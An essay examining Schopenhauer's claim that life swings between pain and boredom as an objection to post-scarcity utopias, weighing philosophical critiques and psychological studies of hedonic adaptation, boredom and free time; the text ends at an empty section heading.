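# Schopenhauer's pendulum between pain and boredom as an objection to post-scarcity utopias

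## What Schopenhauer claimed and why it threatens utopias

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) held that human life swings like a pendulum between pain and boredom. People suffer while they lack what they want, and when they get it too easily they suffer from boredom. This pendulum claim bears on any plan for a better society, and most of all on post-scarcity, a condition in which a society can meet everyone's material wants with little or no human labour. If Schopenhauer was right, such a society would end poverty and drudgery but leave its members suffering from boredom.

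Schopenhauer came from a merchant family in Danzig (now Gdańsk) and left a business apprenticeship at nineteen to study. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Schopenhauer*, his main work, *The World as Will and Representation*, came out in December 1818, dated 1819, and he added a second volume in 1844. The same entry dates *Parerga and Paralipomena* to 1851. This collection of essays, whose Greek title means "appendices and omissions", finally brought him readers. English translators have translated the last word of the main work's title differently. R. B. Haldane and J. Kemp called it *The World As Will And Idea*, and Jonathan Bennett calls his modernised version, launched in 2023, *The World as Will and Presentation*.

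Schopenhauer is the standard example of a philosophical pessimist, someone who thinks suffering belongs to the nature of life and non-existence would be preferable. His pendulum claim is narrower. Byron Simmons argues in *Schopenhauer's Pessimism* that the first volume used it only against optimism, the view that life is good and happiness is its purpose. The arguments that non-existence would be better came mostly in 1844. So a person can worry about utopia because of the pendulum without wishing the world had never existed.

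### The will

Schopenhauer used "will" to mean a blind striving, without final goal, that he took to be the inner nature of everything, not just the power to make decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reached this view by starting from the body. A person can look at their own hand from the outside, as a surgeon would, and can also feel it from within as they move it. Schopenhauer called what they feel from within will, and then supposed that every other object has an inner nature of the same kind. This is a long leap from a single case, and the scope of the pendulum claim depends a good deal on whether one accepts it.

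In §56 of his main work, Schopenhauer argues that striving has no final goal, so each satisfaction is only the start of a new striving. Gravity would go on pulling even if the whole universe had already collapsed into a ball. A plant grows until it produces a seed, which begins the same process again. Human wanting is the same striving, only conscious. He defines suffering as the blocking of the will by an obstacle between it and its current goal, and satisfaction, wellbeing and happiness as reaching that goal. Simmons points out that Schopenhauer had in mind the active pursuit of something, not an idle wish for better weather.

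### The pendulum

In §57, Schopenhauer applies this to living creatures, and above all to people. He argues that all willing starts from need, and need hurts, so a being whose whole nature is to will starts out in pain. If it gets what it needs at once, its will still strives, because striving is all the will is, but has nothing to strive for. In Haldane and Kemp's translation, "a terrible void and ennui comes over it", and existence itself becomes a burden. Its life therefore "swings like a pendulum backwards and forwards between pain and ennui". He adds that once people had moved all pain and torment into hell, they had only boredom left for heaven. In §59, he remarks that Dante found ample material for his hell in the actual world but none for his paradise, and had to fill it with instruction from Beatrice, an ancestor and various saints.

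Simmons notes that Schopenhauer describes boredom as a longing without a definite object. The bored person still wills but has nothing to direct the willing toward, which is why Schopenhauer counts boredom as suffering and not just as the absence of fun.

In this account, satisfaction does harm when it comes too easily, but Schopenhauer concedes that life goes best when it follows the wish neither too quickly nor too slowly. In §60 he says that most people know what they want and pursue it with enough success to avoid despair and enough failure to avoid boredom. A tolerable life therefore includes some failure. A society of plenty shortens the gap between wish and satisfaction, ideally to nothing, and so removes the only conditions under which he thinks people do fairly well. This seems the most persuasive part of the case against utopia, and it depends very little on his metaphysics.

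His evidence comes from history and daily life. He observes that governments guard against boredom as they do against famine, because either can drive people to the greatest excesses. He cites the Roman crowd's demand for bread and circuses as an example. In Philadelphia's penitentiary system, the only punishment was solitude and idleness, which drove some prisoners to suicide. He says that common people suffer from want and fashionable people from boredom, while the middle classes suffer want on the six weekdays and boredom on Sunday.

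The Philadelphia case is the most dramatic of these but the weakest evidence, because a prisoner in solitary confinement has not had his wants met. He has lost company, freedom and occupation, and presumably wants all three. The circuses suggest that boredom is a real danger, but if they keep a crowd content they are also a remedy, and a rich society can provide plenty of entertainment. The fashionable world is a better test because its members lived in something close to post-scarcity. In the 1851 essays, which T. Bailey Saunders translated in *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer*, Schopenhauer describes the idle rich rushing from place to place and asking on arrival what amusements there are, like beggars asking where they can get a dole. Such people are easy to recognise, but Schopenhauer was describing the ones he noticed and had no count of the rich who lived differently.

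Schopenhauer is also less consistent about who gets bored than a summary may suggest. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boredom*, he treats a tendency to boredom as a sign of intelligence. That fits his view that humans know boredom well and wild animals do not know it at all. But when he compares humans with one another, he says nearly the opposite. In "The Wisdom of Life", one of the 1851 essays, he claims that dull minds crave excitement, while minds with inner wealth have little room for boredom. Such minds also have a greater capacity for pain, but this might matter little in a society that had removed most of the outward causes of pain. A population of cultivated people might then be in much less danger than his general formula implies, though he would have answered that such people are rare.

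### The land of plenty

Schopenhauer's most direct attack on utopia is in the second volume of *Parerga and Paralipomena*, at §152. The quotations here are from R. J. Hollingdale's translation, reprinted by Boston University in *Selected readings on Suffering and the Wisdom of Life* (2019). Schopenhauer imagines the human race moved to "a Utopia where everything grows of its own accord", where turkeys fly about ready-roasted and lovers find and keep one another without any trouble. He predicts that "some men would die of boredom or hang themselves", while others would fight and kill one another, and that together they would create more suffering than nature now inflicts. He concludes that the only form of existence that suits such a race is the one it already has.

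Saunders's translation calls the place "a paradise of luxury and ease" and leaves out the word "some" and the concluding sentence. Hollingdale's version makes the prediction more moderate and more believable. But his "Utopia" sounds more political than the original German word, *Schlaraffenland*, the folk-tale country of roast fowl and idleness.

Everyone in this country has food and lovers, so nobody has to fight over them. The violence must have another cause. Boredom is one candidate, and Schopenhauer suggests another a few lines earlier. He writes that human arrogance would swell into folly and even madness without the pressure of want, toil and frustration, just as the human body would burst without the pressure of the atmosphere. He adds that people need a certain amount of trouble, as a ship needs ballast. This mechanism is separate from the pendulum, and he supports it with little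 more than these two comparisons.

More than thirty years earlier, at the end of §62 of the main work, he had considered a more sober utopia, in which the state did its job perfectly and people used their united powers to bring the rest of nature under control. The result might be something like the Promised Land, but Schopenhauer gave several reasons not to hope for it. No state had come near this goal. Countless other ills would replace those that people removed, and if all ills were removed, boredom would set in. Individuals would still quarrel over small things, and the large quarrels that the law forbade them would return as wars between nations. If humanity overcame all this, it would eventually overpopulate the planet.

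This is closer than the roast turkeys to what people now mean by post-scarcity, because human skill produces the plenty. It also mixes different kinds of objections, and only the one about boredom comes from the pendulum claim. War and overpopulation are forecasts, and the pendulum claim could still hold in a society that avoided both. The idea that new ills replace old ones goes with a hypothesis he suggests in §57, that each person's nature fixes how much pain they suffer, whatever their circumstances.

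### The objection in steps

Without the turkeys, the objection runs as follows.

1. Abundance removes want.
2. A life without want is boring.
3. Boredom is a form of suffering.
4. So abundance does not end suffering.

Step 1 assumes more in utopia's favor than Schopenhauer would. Material plenty does not remove jealousy, envy or ambition, which he lists in §57 among the forms pain takes once people no longer have to worry about staying alive. This helps his case because it turns the argument into a dilemma. People in the utopia are in pain if they still want things they cannot have, and bored if they get everything at once.

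The dilemma works only if there is no good condition between pain and boredom, so the argument depends mostly on step 2. Schopenhauer thinks people whose wants are met would not simply enjoy themselves, because satisfaction is only the ending of a want or pain and never a good felt in its own right. This thesis is called the negativity of happiness. Without some such thesis, step 2 is a guess about how people would spend their time.

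The conclusion is also weaker than his rhetoric, because suffering might remain and still be a small fraction of what it was. Most people would rather be bored, with enough to eat and their children alive, than starving. To show that abundance would be no improvement, Schopenhauer has to claim that boredom is as bad as want, and he does call the struggle against boredom just as painful as the struggle against want. In the 1851 passage he goes further and claims that the land of plenty would be worse than the present world. His best evidence for any of this is the prison suicides, but those prisoners had been deprived of nearly everything.

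How serious the threat is depends on who lives in the utopia. In its weak form, the objection is that human beings as they are now would be bored if they had plenty. The strong form applies to every possible utopia, whatever its design and inhabitants. The land-of-plenty passage supports only the weak form, since Schopenhauer is describing what suits "a race such as this". The strong form depends on his metaphysics. In §65 he calls a final satisfaction of the will unthinkable, since the will can no more reach a point where it stops willing than time can begin or end. If that is true of everything that exists, redesigning the inhabitants will not help. Making them cleverer would make them suffer more, since he claims in §56 that suffering grows with clarity of mind.

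Someone who rejects the metaphysics still has to answer the weak form, which is a claim about human psychology. But the weak form leaves room for remedies. Planners could leave some difficulty in the world, or people could change themselves, as they can in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls deep utopia, a technologically mature world where human effort serves no practical need and human minds can be altered. If ordinary people flourished amid plenty, neither bored nor otherwise distressed, both forms would fail. If they were bored, that would mainly support the weak form, because their boredom tells us little about other kinds of beings.

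### Two ways out

Schopenhauer did not think life was only misery. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account of boredom has two exceptions: the person absorbed in art and the saint who has denied the will.

People become absorbed in art or natural beauty when they stop considering what a thing can do for them and simply look at it. For that moment, Schopenhauer says in §38, "the wheel of Ixion stands still" (in Greek myth, Ixion turns for ever on a wheel as a punishment). They want nothing, so they feel neither pain nor boredom. His examples include Dutch still lifes. He thought a painter who could attend so calmly to such insignificant objects must have been in this state, and that viewers could share it through the picture. The state ends as soon as the viewer connects the object with their own concerns, and he thought most people could hardly reach it at all.

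Utopias promise to give people what they want, but aesthetic contemplation does not come from satisfying desires. Schopenhauer says that in this state it makes no difference whether one watches the sunset from a prison or a palace. If so, a society that moves everyone into palaces has not brought them any closer to contemplation. He also doubted that the free time plenty provides would lead most people to contemplate sunsets or paintings. In §39 he writes that a person in a silent, empty landscape, with nothing to want or fear, will either contemplate it or fall prey to boredom, depending on what sort of mind they have. He offers no real evidence that the capacity for contemplation must stay as rare as he found it, and a utopian could fairly challenge him on that.

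The other way out is ascetic denial of the will, in which a person understands what willing is and gives it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists moral awareness among Schopenhauer's routes to tranquillity, though he thought the highest goodness leads to this same renunciation. In §65 he calls denial of the will the "only radical cure" and everything else a painkiller. Denial of the will is close to the reverse of what utopias offer, since the ascetic stops wanting things instead of getting them.

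The saint lives without want but is not bored, because he has stopped willing. The rich idler has run out of things to pursue but goes on willing, and this torments him. A utopia can provide whatever people ask for, but on Schopenhauer's account this cannot stop them from willing, so it can leave them as bored as the idler.

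## The argument from the nature of desire

Schopenhauer thought he could show, without surveying how people live, that willing makes them suffer. In §59 he says that a catalogue of human miseries would have no end, and that critics could accuse him of choosing the worst cases. He preferred to begin with what desire is and work out what a life full of desires must be like. He called this kind of argument a priori. Patrick Hassan explains in *Striving as Suffering* that Schopenhauer meant it rested on features every human life shares, not that it owed nothing to experience. This makes it a stronger objection to utopia than any list of miseries, because reforms can fix particular problems, such as bad hospitals, but could not fix a fault in desire itself.

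### Happiness as relief

The argument depends on Schopenhauer's claim in §58 that happiness is negative. People enjoy getting something, he says, only because they wanted it. To want something is to lack it, and the lack is painful. Once they have it, the want stops and so does the pleasure. A hungry man who has eaten is only back where he would have been if he had never got hungry. Schopenhauer thinks this explains why people hardly notice their health or their possessions until they lose them.

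Schopenhauer finds confirmation in art. Epics and plays show heroes struggling towards happiness and end as soon as the heroes reach it, because a happy hero gives the poet nothing more to show. A melody wanders away from its keynote and comes back, and holding the keynote after that would bore the audience. These are good observations, but a simpler explanation for them is that contentment can be dull to watch even when it is pleasant to have.

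Simmons explains that Schopenhauer needs this thesis to rule out anything good between pain and boredom. In *Does Schopenhauer accept any positive pleasures?*, Joshua Fox (2022) adds that the thesis cannot have exceptions. If pleasure is only the absence of pain, more of it can raise the value of a life to zero but never above. If even one pleasure is good in itself, the value of life depends on how much of that pleasure people can get. A rich society could presumably provide a lot of it.

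Apparent exceptions are easy to find. Simmons mentions the smell of someone cooking in another room and beautiful music that wakes a sleeper. People can enjoy these without first longing for them. Plato, whose account of pleasure influenced Schopenhauer's, made exceptions for pleasant smells and the joys of the intellect. In §58 itself, Schopenhauer calls the will-less contemplation of beauty the only pure happiness, with no suffering or need before it.

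Fox argues that Schopenhauer still allowed no exceptions. On this reading, pain requires both a frustrated will and awareness of the frustration, so there are two ways to relieve it. Food removes the frustration, while a lovely smell or a painting only distracts the person from it, and they mistake the relief for something positively good.

Some pleasures surely work like this, such as watching a film at the end of a bad week. But if all pleasures did, people with fewer troubles would need less distraction, and a rose would give miserable people much more pleasure than contented ones. In fact, very unhappy people often cannot enjoy such things at all.

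### Hassan's reconstruction

Schopenhauer never set out his argument formally. Hassan reconstructs it from five premises.

1. People perpetually strive to satisfy their desires.
2. Striving involves dissatisfaction, and this is painful.
3. Satisfying a desire brings only fleeting pleasure and then leaves people open to boredom.
4. Boredom involves dissatisfaction too, and this is also painful.
5. People overcome boredom only by striving for something new.

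The conclusion is that suffering is the fundamental feature of human experience. The premises describe a cycle in which people suffer while they pursue things and again when they have nothing to pursue, but not how much they suffer in either phase. By "fundamental" Hassan means that suffering comes from human nature rather than bad luck, which could be true of slight pain as well as terrible pain.

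Most critics have attacked the premise that striving is painful. This can mean either that pain makes people strive or that striving itself hurts. Hunger is painful in both ways, since an empty stomach sends a man out to look for food and every closed shop adds to his frustration. Schopenhauer believes both claims, but his pessimism depends on the second, because people would have little to complain about if a small pain merely started them on a long and enjoyable pursuit.

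### The runner who would not take a taxi

One objection is that people value striving itself, even when it is hard and painful. A marathon runner who took a taxi to the finish line would miss what she came for. Hassan traces this objection to the German philosophers Eugen Dühring, in 1865, and Georg Simmel, in the early twentieth century. Mark Migotti revived it in 1995. People also design crosswords, sports and video games so that the goal is hard to reach, which would be strange if striving only hurt. Simmons adds that someone who enjoys dancing at a party enjoys it while dancing, not on stopping. Such pleasures do not seem to be satisfactions, so they also count against the negativity of happiness.

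Schopenhauer knew about these pleasures. In an 1851 passage that Hassan quotes, he says that struggling against resistance is as necessary for people "as digging is for moles", and that winning such struggles makes them happy. He can still insist that some painful lack makes the runner start, perhaps a need to feel strong or capable. Hassan allows this but points out that it does not answer the objection, which is about what running is like once she has started.

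Several critics think the argument uses "suffering" in two senses. Schopenhauer defines suffering as the blocking of the will. By that definition, a marathon runner at mile ten is suffering because she has sixteen miles left, but she isn't necessarily having a bad time. Migotti and Noël Carroll accuse Schopenhauer of switching from this technical sense to the ordinary one, so that he shows life to be full of obstacles and concludes that it is full of misery. The accusation seems right, at least if the argument is supposed to work without further evidence.

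Hassan therefore considers a weaker premise, that striving hurts when it goes on for too long. This is much easier to believe, but it no longer follows that people suffer simply because they strive. To make up the loss, he brings in a series of observations:

- Christopher Janaway argues that every episode of willing involves some painfully felt lack, even if it is far from misery.
- David Woods asks readers to consider the whole person, who has a great many desires at once. Schopenhauer thought at least ten wishes go unfulfilled for every one that is granted.
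- David Benatar, who defends a similar pessimism, points out that people with cancer want the cure and not the fight.
- Schopenhauer held that pain affects people more deeply than pleasure, and invited doubters to compare the feelings of an animal eating another with those of the animal being eaten.

Hassan concludes that the a priori argument fails by itself, and that even with this support it may at most require optimists to show why life is worth living.

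These repairs do little to support an objection to utopia. Cancer and hunger are among the first things a utopian would try to get rid of, and a rich society could grant many of the ten wishes, though not all, since some are wishes for another person's love. If striving hurts mainly when it drags on or when people have no choice about it, that is a reason to want abundance. Only Janaway's point would apply equally in a land of plenty, but the runner evidently thinks a slight ache at the start of every pursuit is worth putting up with.

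### Is every desire an aversion?

A bolder defence would deny that the runner is drawn to anything. Fox, in *All Desire is Aversion*, disputes the common view that Schopenhauer merely asserted his theory of desire. Everyone grants that some desires are aversions, which push a person away from a bad state such as hunger, sexual frustration or boredom. According to Fox, Schopenhauer argues that all other desires are these same few aversions in different forms. If so, the marathon runner runs to escape something, most likely boredom.

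Fox defended this picture to the philosopher Agnes Callard and the economist Robin Hanson in the *Minds Almost Meeting* episode *Passion. with Joshua Fox*. Callard relayed her children's objection that they eat dinner because they are hungry but dessert because it is nice. Fox suggested on Schopenhauer's behalf that wanting dessert is unpleasant until one gets it, or else that the taste distracts the eater from other pains. Hanson pointed out that racing drivers spend most of a race trying to avoid mistakes and are still delighted to win. Fox replied that their delight depends on how they wanted to win. A driver who cared only about escaping his own faults would feel relief at the finish and could feel nothing better.

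People often act to escape something, but as that reply shows, Schopenhauer's theory requires that they never act because something attracts them. Hanson observed that a single clear example of attraction would refute him.

One way to look for an example is to imagine a pill that removes the runner's wish to run the marathon and leaves her calm and not bored. If her wish is only an irritation, the pill does everything the race would do, and faster. Someone with a headache would readily take the equivalent pill, but many runners would probably refuse, because they want to run the race and not merely to stop wanting to. Schopenhauer could answer that they are deceived about what they are after, and his own cure, the denial of the will, is similar to the pill. But he would then need some independent reason to think them deceived, because being able to redescribe every desire as an escape does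 not show that every desire is one.

Suppose the theory is right anyway. The inhabitants of Schopenhauer's land of plenty have roast turkeys and faithful lovers, which takes care of hunger and sexual frustration. Boredom is the only aversion left on the list, so everything these people do must be an attempt to escape it. Fox's defence would make the case against utopia depend almost entirely on what boredom is.

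### Does the pendulum have two ends?

Schopenhauer's account makes boredom hard to explain, because a bored person has no goal and so nothing seems to be blocking the will. Simmons reports that most interpreters, including the philosopher Bernard Reginster, solve this problem with a "will to will". On this view, besides ordinary desires for food or fame, people have a desire to have desires, or to be pursuing something. When they have nothing to pursue, they feel the frustration of this desire as boredom.

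On this reading, all suffering comes from unmet desire, so pain and boredom, the two ends of Schopenhauer's pendulum, have the same cause. While someone is pursuing a goal, his desire for it is unmet, and as soon as he reaches it, he has an unmet desire for something to pursue. He can never satisfy both desires at once, so complete satisfaction is impossible, not just rare.

But complete satisfaction may not be worth having. If the runner enjoys running, she already has the pursuit she wanted, and not having finished yet does her no harm. The trap is painful only if pursuit is painful, which the marathon example put in doubt.

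The will to will also poses a problem for the objection to utopia. If boredom is an unmet want, bored people do not have all their wants met. Providing them with food but nothing to do would be a serious failure of planning, but one that planners could try to correct.

In "Schopenhauer on boredom" (2022), which Simmons summarises, Fox disagrees with this reading and argues that the frustrated desire is for mental activity. The pendulum still has only one end, but the remedy for boredom is easier to supply, because a good conversation or a difficult proof will occupy the mind without depriving anyone of something they need. Fox's reading fits Schopenhauer's remark that people with inner wealth have little room for boredom.

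Woods disagrees with both interpretations. He takes the torment of boredom to be a sensation in its own right rather than the feeling of a frustrated desire to desire, which would make boredom a separate end of the pendulum again. A passage from Schopenhauer that Meek (2019) reposted in *Schopenhauer On Boredom's Harsh Message* gives him some support, since it describes boredom as "the sensation of the emptiness of existence". Schopenhauer argues that if life had value in itself, merely existing would satisfy people and nobody would be bored.

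Simmons objects that people might be bored because they have turned their attention away from life and so miss its value. He also suggests that Schopenhauer could reply that boredom comes when distractions run out and people have to face their existence. The argument is also weak because something can be valuable without being satisfying when nobody is doing anything with it. An hour spent staring at a violin would be dull, but this doesn't show that violins lack value. Schopenhauer admits in the same passage that people take pleasure in existence while they are striving or using their intellect, and these activities make up a good deal of life.

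The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900), who began as an admirer of Schopenhauer, explained boredom differently. In *Nietzsche's New Happiness*, Reginster contrasts their accounts of why people are so often disappointed when they get what they wanted. Schopenhauer thought the things they wanted had no value in themselves, while Nietzsche thought boredom showed that people desire challenging activity. If Nietzsche was right, difficulty is part of what people want, and not just something they put up with to stay occupied. That would explain why the runner refuses the taxi, and why easy success disappoints people, without supposing that everything they pursue is worthless.

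Nietzsche also had an answer to the claim that all desire is aversion. According to *Nietzsche on the Value of Valuing the Passions* (Fox, 2026), he understood a passion as a desire so strong that a person pursues its object whatever harm results. Someone who accepts almost any harm for the sake of something is not spending life avoiding harm. But people can also hate a passion and pursue its object only to be free of it, so this answer works only for those who value the passion itself and want it to last.

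Nietzsche's evidence was that ambitious spectators enjoy *Macbeth*, he thought because it makes ambition attractive even though ambition destroys the hero. This is not very strong evidence, since the spectators go home unharmed. People who give up comfort for years to work on something, and dread finishing it, are a better example. To support his charge that Schopenhauer mistook his own psychology for everyone's, Nietzsche needs to show only that some people are like this, not that most are or could be.

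### Nick and the Ferrari

Hassan illustrates these points with the example of Nick, who longs for a Ferrari and works extra shifts to pay for it. If he gets the money at once, he has nothing to strive for and is liable to be bored. If he has to wait a bearable time, the prospect of the car excites him and he may enjoy working towards it. If the wait is too long, the excitement wears off and he becomes painfully frustrated. Hassan suggests that the enjoyable stage is fragile, and therefore probably rare, because the task has to be neither too easy nor too hard.

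The example fits Schopenhauer's concession in §57 about the right interval between wish and satisfaction. Schopenhauer and Hassan agree that Nick does best with the bearable wait, but they disagree about how good it is for him. If happiness is only relief, even the ideal wait is mildly painful, and Nick would have been no worse off if he had never heard of Ferraris. If pursuit can be enjoyable in itself, wanting the car has made his life better.

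Either way, this concession seriously weakens the case against abundance. The interval between wanting something and getting it can be too long as well as too short, and for most people who have ever gone hungry it was too long. Shortening it helps until it reaches the best length. Abundance also does not shorten every interval. Nick can have the car this afternoon, but if he then decides to race it, no amount of money will make him a good racing driver by the evening. And the enjoyable stage may be rare mainly because most people cannot choose what they struggle with, whereas someone with plenty of time and money can choose a harder or easier mountain to climb.

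The example still has some force. If Nick wins the lottery halfway through his extra shifts, he cannot get the old excitement back by putting the winnings in a drawer and pretending to save. The runner can refuse the taxi because nothing outside the race depends on her reaching the finish, but a man who used to work so that his children could eat cannot simply decide to be needed in that way again.

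The strong form of the objection, which applies to every possible utopia, fails as a proof. It assumes that striving always hurts and that satisfaction is never more than relief. A defender can keep both assumptions by explaining away the dancers, the desserts and the smell of roses, but this gives everyone else little reason to agree. The weak form still stands. It says that human beings as they are now will be bored, and may be wretched, if they get everything without effort and find nothing else they think worth the effort. Analysing desire cannot show how many people would end up like that.

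## What psychologists have measured

In §57, Schopenhauer hypothesizes that each person's nature fixes how much pain they suffer, so that luck decides only what the pain is about. Psychologists proposed a similar theory about 150 years later and have been testing it ever since. Schopenhauer calls his hypothesis paradoxical but not absurd, and supports it with everyday observations. People in great distress do not notice small annoyances, while people with no serious troubles let trifles spoil their mood. After the first shock of a disaster, people feel much as they did before, and good luck they have long hoped for makes them more contented only briefly. When one worry goes, another takes its place. He also thinks there are at least as many cheerful faces among the poor as among the rich.

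### The treadmill

Psychologists call this drift back to an earlier level hedonic adaptation, and the level a person's set point. In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell compared the process to a treadmill, because people keep running after happiness but stay where they are. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) explain in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* that the classical theories ruled out lasting change and assumed that heredity largely determines the set point. Brickman and Campbell thought everyone returned to neutral, but Schopenhauer rightly expected people to differ, and called the difference temperament. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) report in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* that identical twins raised apart are much more alike in wellbeing than fraternal twins raised apart.

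In the 1978 study that made the treadmill famous, Brickman and two colleagues concluded that lottery winners were no happier than other people, and that people with paraplegia were not much less happy than those who could walk. The evidence was weaker than the study's reputation suggests. According to Newser's *Winning the Lottery Is No Curse*, the study included only 22 winners, too few to reveal a moderate difference. Diener and colleagues re-examined the figures for the paralysed group and found it less happy by about three quarters of a standard deviation, which most psychologists would call a large gap.

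Oswald and Winkelmann, in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, had better data from a German survey in which researchers question the same people every year. They identified 342 people who had won at least $2,770, Newser reports, and found that winning raised their satisfaction with their income and with life as a whole, most clearly after big wins. A few thousand dollars is not enough to let someone stop working, and life satisfaction is a judgement that can rise while mood from hour to hour stays the same. But lottery studies no longer give much support to the view that good luck makes no difference.

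People adapt to some events more fully than to others. In the German data that Diener and colleagues describe, newlyweds were happier for a while, then returned to their earlier level. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover almost completely. People who divorced or lost their jobs showed lasting drops in life satisfaction, and people who became disabled hardly adapted during the roughly seven years that researchers followed them. Over 17 years, 24% of the Germans moved significantly away from their original level, and 9% moved by about two standard deviations or more, which is a very large change. Most people stayed near their original level, as Schopenhauer would expect, but these shifts show that the level is not fixed.

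Schopenhauer's conjecture that nature fixes each person's measure of pain and wellbeing fits the evidence better if it is limited to pain. In an Australian survey, people's long-run levels of unpleasant emotion were considerably more stable than their levels of pleasant emotion. The conjecture fits comparisons between whole societies less well. Within the United States, income and happiness correlate at only 0.13, which fits his remark that cheerful faces are at least as common among the poor as among the rich. But average wellbeing differs a good deal between countries, and a country's wealth and respect for human rights predict it well. The comparison between countries seems more relevant to a utopia, which would change conditions for everyone at once. However, studies of what happens as a country gets richer have had inconsistent results.

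Even if each person's level of happiness were perfectly fixed, that would be awkward for Schopenhauer's case against the land of plenty. He predicted that plenty would make people more miserable, but it could then make them neither happier nor more miserable.

### What people go back to

Adaptation supports Schopenhauer's claim that no satisfaction lasts. A woman who has longed for a house by the sea is delighted for some months, then stops noticing the sea and starts wanting a bigger kitchen. But the pendulum claim also requires that the ordinary state she returns to be a bad one, and for most people it seems to be fairly good. Diener and colleagues report that pleasant emotions outweighed unpleasant ones in about three quarters of the samples in one review, and that 80% of respondents to the World Values Survey said they were very or quite happy. Most people also scored above neutral among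 the Amish, the Maasai and the Inughuit of Greenland, so the finding is not limited to rich cities. The house may therefore bring the woman no lasting gain in happiness and still leave her fairly happy.

Schopenhauer gives a reason to doubt such surveys in §59, where he says that people do their best to hide their misfortunes because they know others will seldom feel sympathy and will usually feel satisfaction at having escaped the same thing. Some respondents surely do hide their unhappiness. But widowed and disabled people report lower satisfaction on the same questions, which would be unlikely if everyone were hiding their misfortunes. Surveys cannot settle whether the middle of a questionnaire scale is the point at which a life stops being bad.

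### Wanting and liking

Schopenhauer could also accept the surveys and say that these contented people are merely relieved, since he thought pleasure was only the ending of a want. Diener and colleagues present data in which pleasant and unpleasant emotions both decline with age, which fits his view if older people want less and so have less to be relieved of.

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has done experiments that come close to testing the idea. A rat that tastes sugar licks its lips, much as a human baby does, and a rat that tastes something bitter gapes. Berridge treats these expressions as signs of how much the animal likes the taste. In 1998 he and Terry Robinson reported on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine, a chemical involved in pursuing rewards, from the relevant parts of their brains. These rats made no effort to eat and would have starved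 with food beside them, but they licked their lips as normal rats do when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths. They seemed to like the sugar without being driven to get it.

Wanting can also occur without much liking. Extra dopamine makes rats work harder for sugar without making them show more enjoyment when they taste it. Berridge and Robinson think something similar happens to addicts, whose craving for a drug grows while their enjoyment of it stays the same or falls. This helps Schopenhauer's case, because it would explain why people chase things that disappoint them.

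The rats without dopamine are evidence against Schopenhauer, but they aren't decisive. They had stopped pursuing food, but their bodies still needed it, so the sugar may have relieved some discomfort. Lip-licking is also only indirect evidence of what a rat feels. Berridge's work makes it hard to believe that pleasure always depends on striving, but it may still always depend on some lack. Callard's children, who want dessert when they are no longer hungry, are still a harder case for Schopenhauer than the rats.

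### How often people are bored

*Fast forward to boredom*, a paper on digital media, defines boredom as an "aversive state of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". If that is right, Schopenhauer was correct to count boredom as a form of suffering, though it may be a mild one. The definition also fits the readings of Schopenhauer in which boredom is itself an unmet want.

Schopenhauer relied on anecdotes to judge how common boredom is. Alycia Chin and colleagues (2017) used experience sampling, collecting 1.1 million reports from 3,867 American adults about what they were doing and feeling at regular intervals during the day. Participants reported boredom in 2.8% of half-hour periods, and 63% of them reported it at least once in ten days. Boredom tended to come with loneliness, anger, sadness and worry, which again suggests that it is unpleasant.

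The 2.8% figure is low, but most of these Americans presumably had jobs and bills, which Schopenhauer would expect to keep boredom away. The difference between income groups is a greater problem for him. People with lower incomes were bored more often, whereas he thought the common people suffered from want and the fashionable world from boredom. Perhaps poorer people are bored because they lack things, such as interesting jobs and money for amusements, in which case abundance would help.

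One trend lends Schopenhauer's view some support. *Fast forward to boredom* cites surveys in which boredom among young people rose between 2008 and 2020, although phones had made entertainment easier to get than ever. The paper suggests that switching between videos may make boredom worse. The trend looks a little like the boredom Schopenhauer expected when satisfaction comes too easily, but teenagers still had to go to school, and much else changed in those years.

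At first glance, the best-known experiment on the subject seems to show that some people will hurt themselves to escape boredom. Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Just think*, left people alone in a bare room for 6 to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. In one of the 11 studies, participants could also press a button to give themselves an electric shock. The results cover 42 people who had already felt the shock and said they would pay to avoid another. Within 15 minutes, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women had shocked themselves. One man, whom the researchers left out of the averages, did it 190 times.

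Kieran Fox and three colleagues (2014) went through the same data in *Is thinking really aversive?* and point out that 57% of the participants never pressed the button. Of the 18 who did, 14 said they were curious about the shock and only 4 mentioned boredom. Twelve had been having pleasant thoughts, about friends or beaches for example. On average, participants found the thinking somewhat enjoyable and the shock only slightly unpleasant. These results make it hard to argue that people were fleeing from their own minds.

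In a less famous study that holds up better, Wilson and colleagues asked 15 people to entertain themselves at home with their thoughts and another 15 to read, listen to music, browse the web or do something similar. Those given activities rated their enjoyment at 6.9 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.2 for those left with their thoughts. People evidently like having something to do, but a rich society could offer them books, music and the web, so this is a weak reason to fear abundance. Participants in the bare-room experiment had handed over their phones and pens. Like the prisoners in Philadelphia, they lacked things that abundance would provide, though only for a quarter of an hour.

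### Too much free time

Abundance would give people more free time, and psychologists can compare people who already have different amounts of it. *Having Too Little or Too Much Time is Linked to Lower Subjective Well-Being* (Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield, 2021) did this using data on 35,375 Americans and two experiments, according to Cooper Health's *A Matter of Time*. People with too little free time felt worse because of stress. Cassie Mogilner Holmes, a co-author, gives rough thresholds in Well+Good's *Is There a 'Free-Time Sweet Spot'?*. Below about two hours a day, more free time goes with greater happiness. Above about five hours, it no longer does, and it can become a problem for people who do not spend it in ways they find worthwhile. The researchers warn in the UCLA Anderson Review that having entire days free may leave people as unhappy as having no time at all.

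This pattern is close to Schopenhauer's remark about the right interval between wish and satisfaction, and is some of the better evidence for him. But surveys cannot show that the free time causes the unhappiness, since some people have long empty days because they are ill or have lost a job. In the experiments, Sharif and colleagues asked participants to imagine having as much as seven free hours every day for months, and people may be poor judges of how they would feel in such a life. Participants who pictured themselves using the time productively did not expect to suffer from having so much of it. If they were right, people need a worthwhile way to spend the day, and a job is only one way to get that.

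### People who have stopped working

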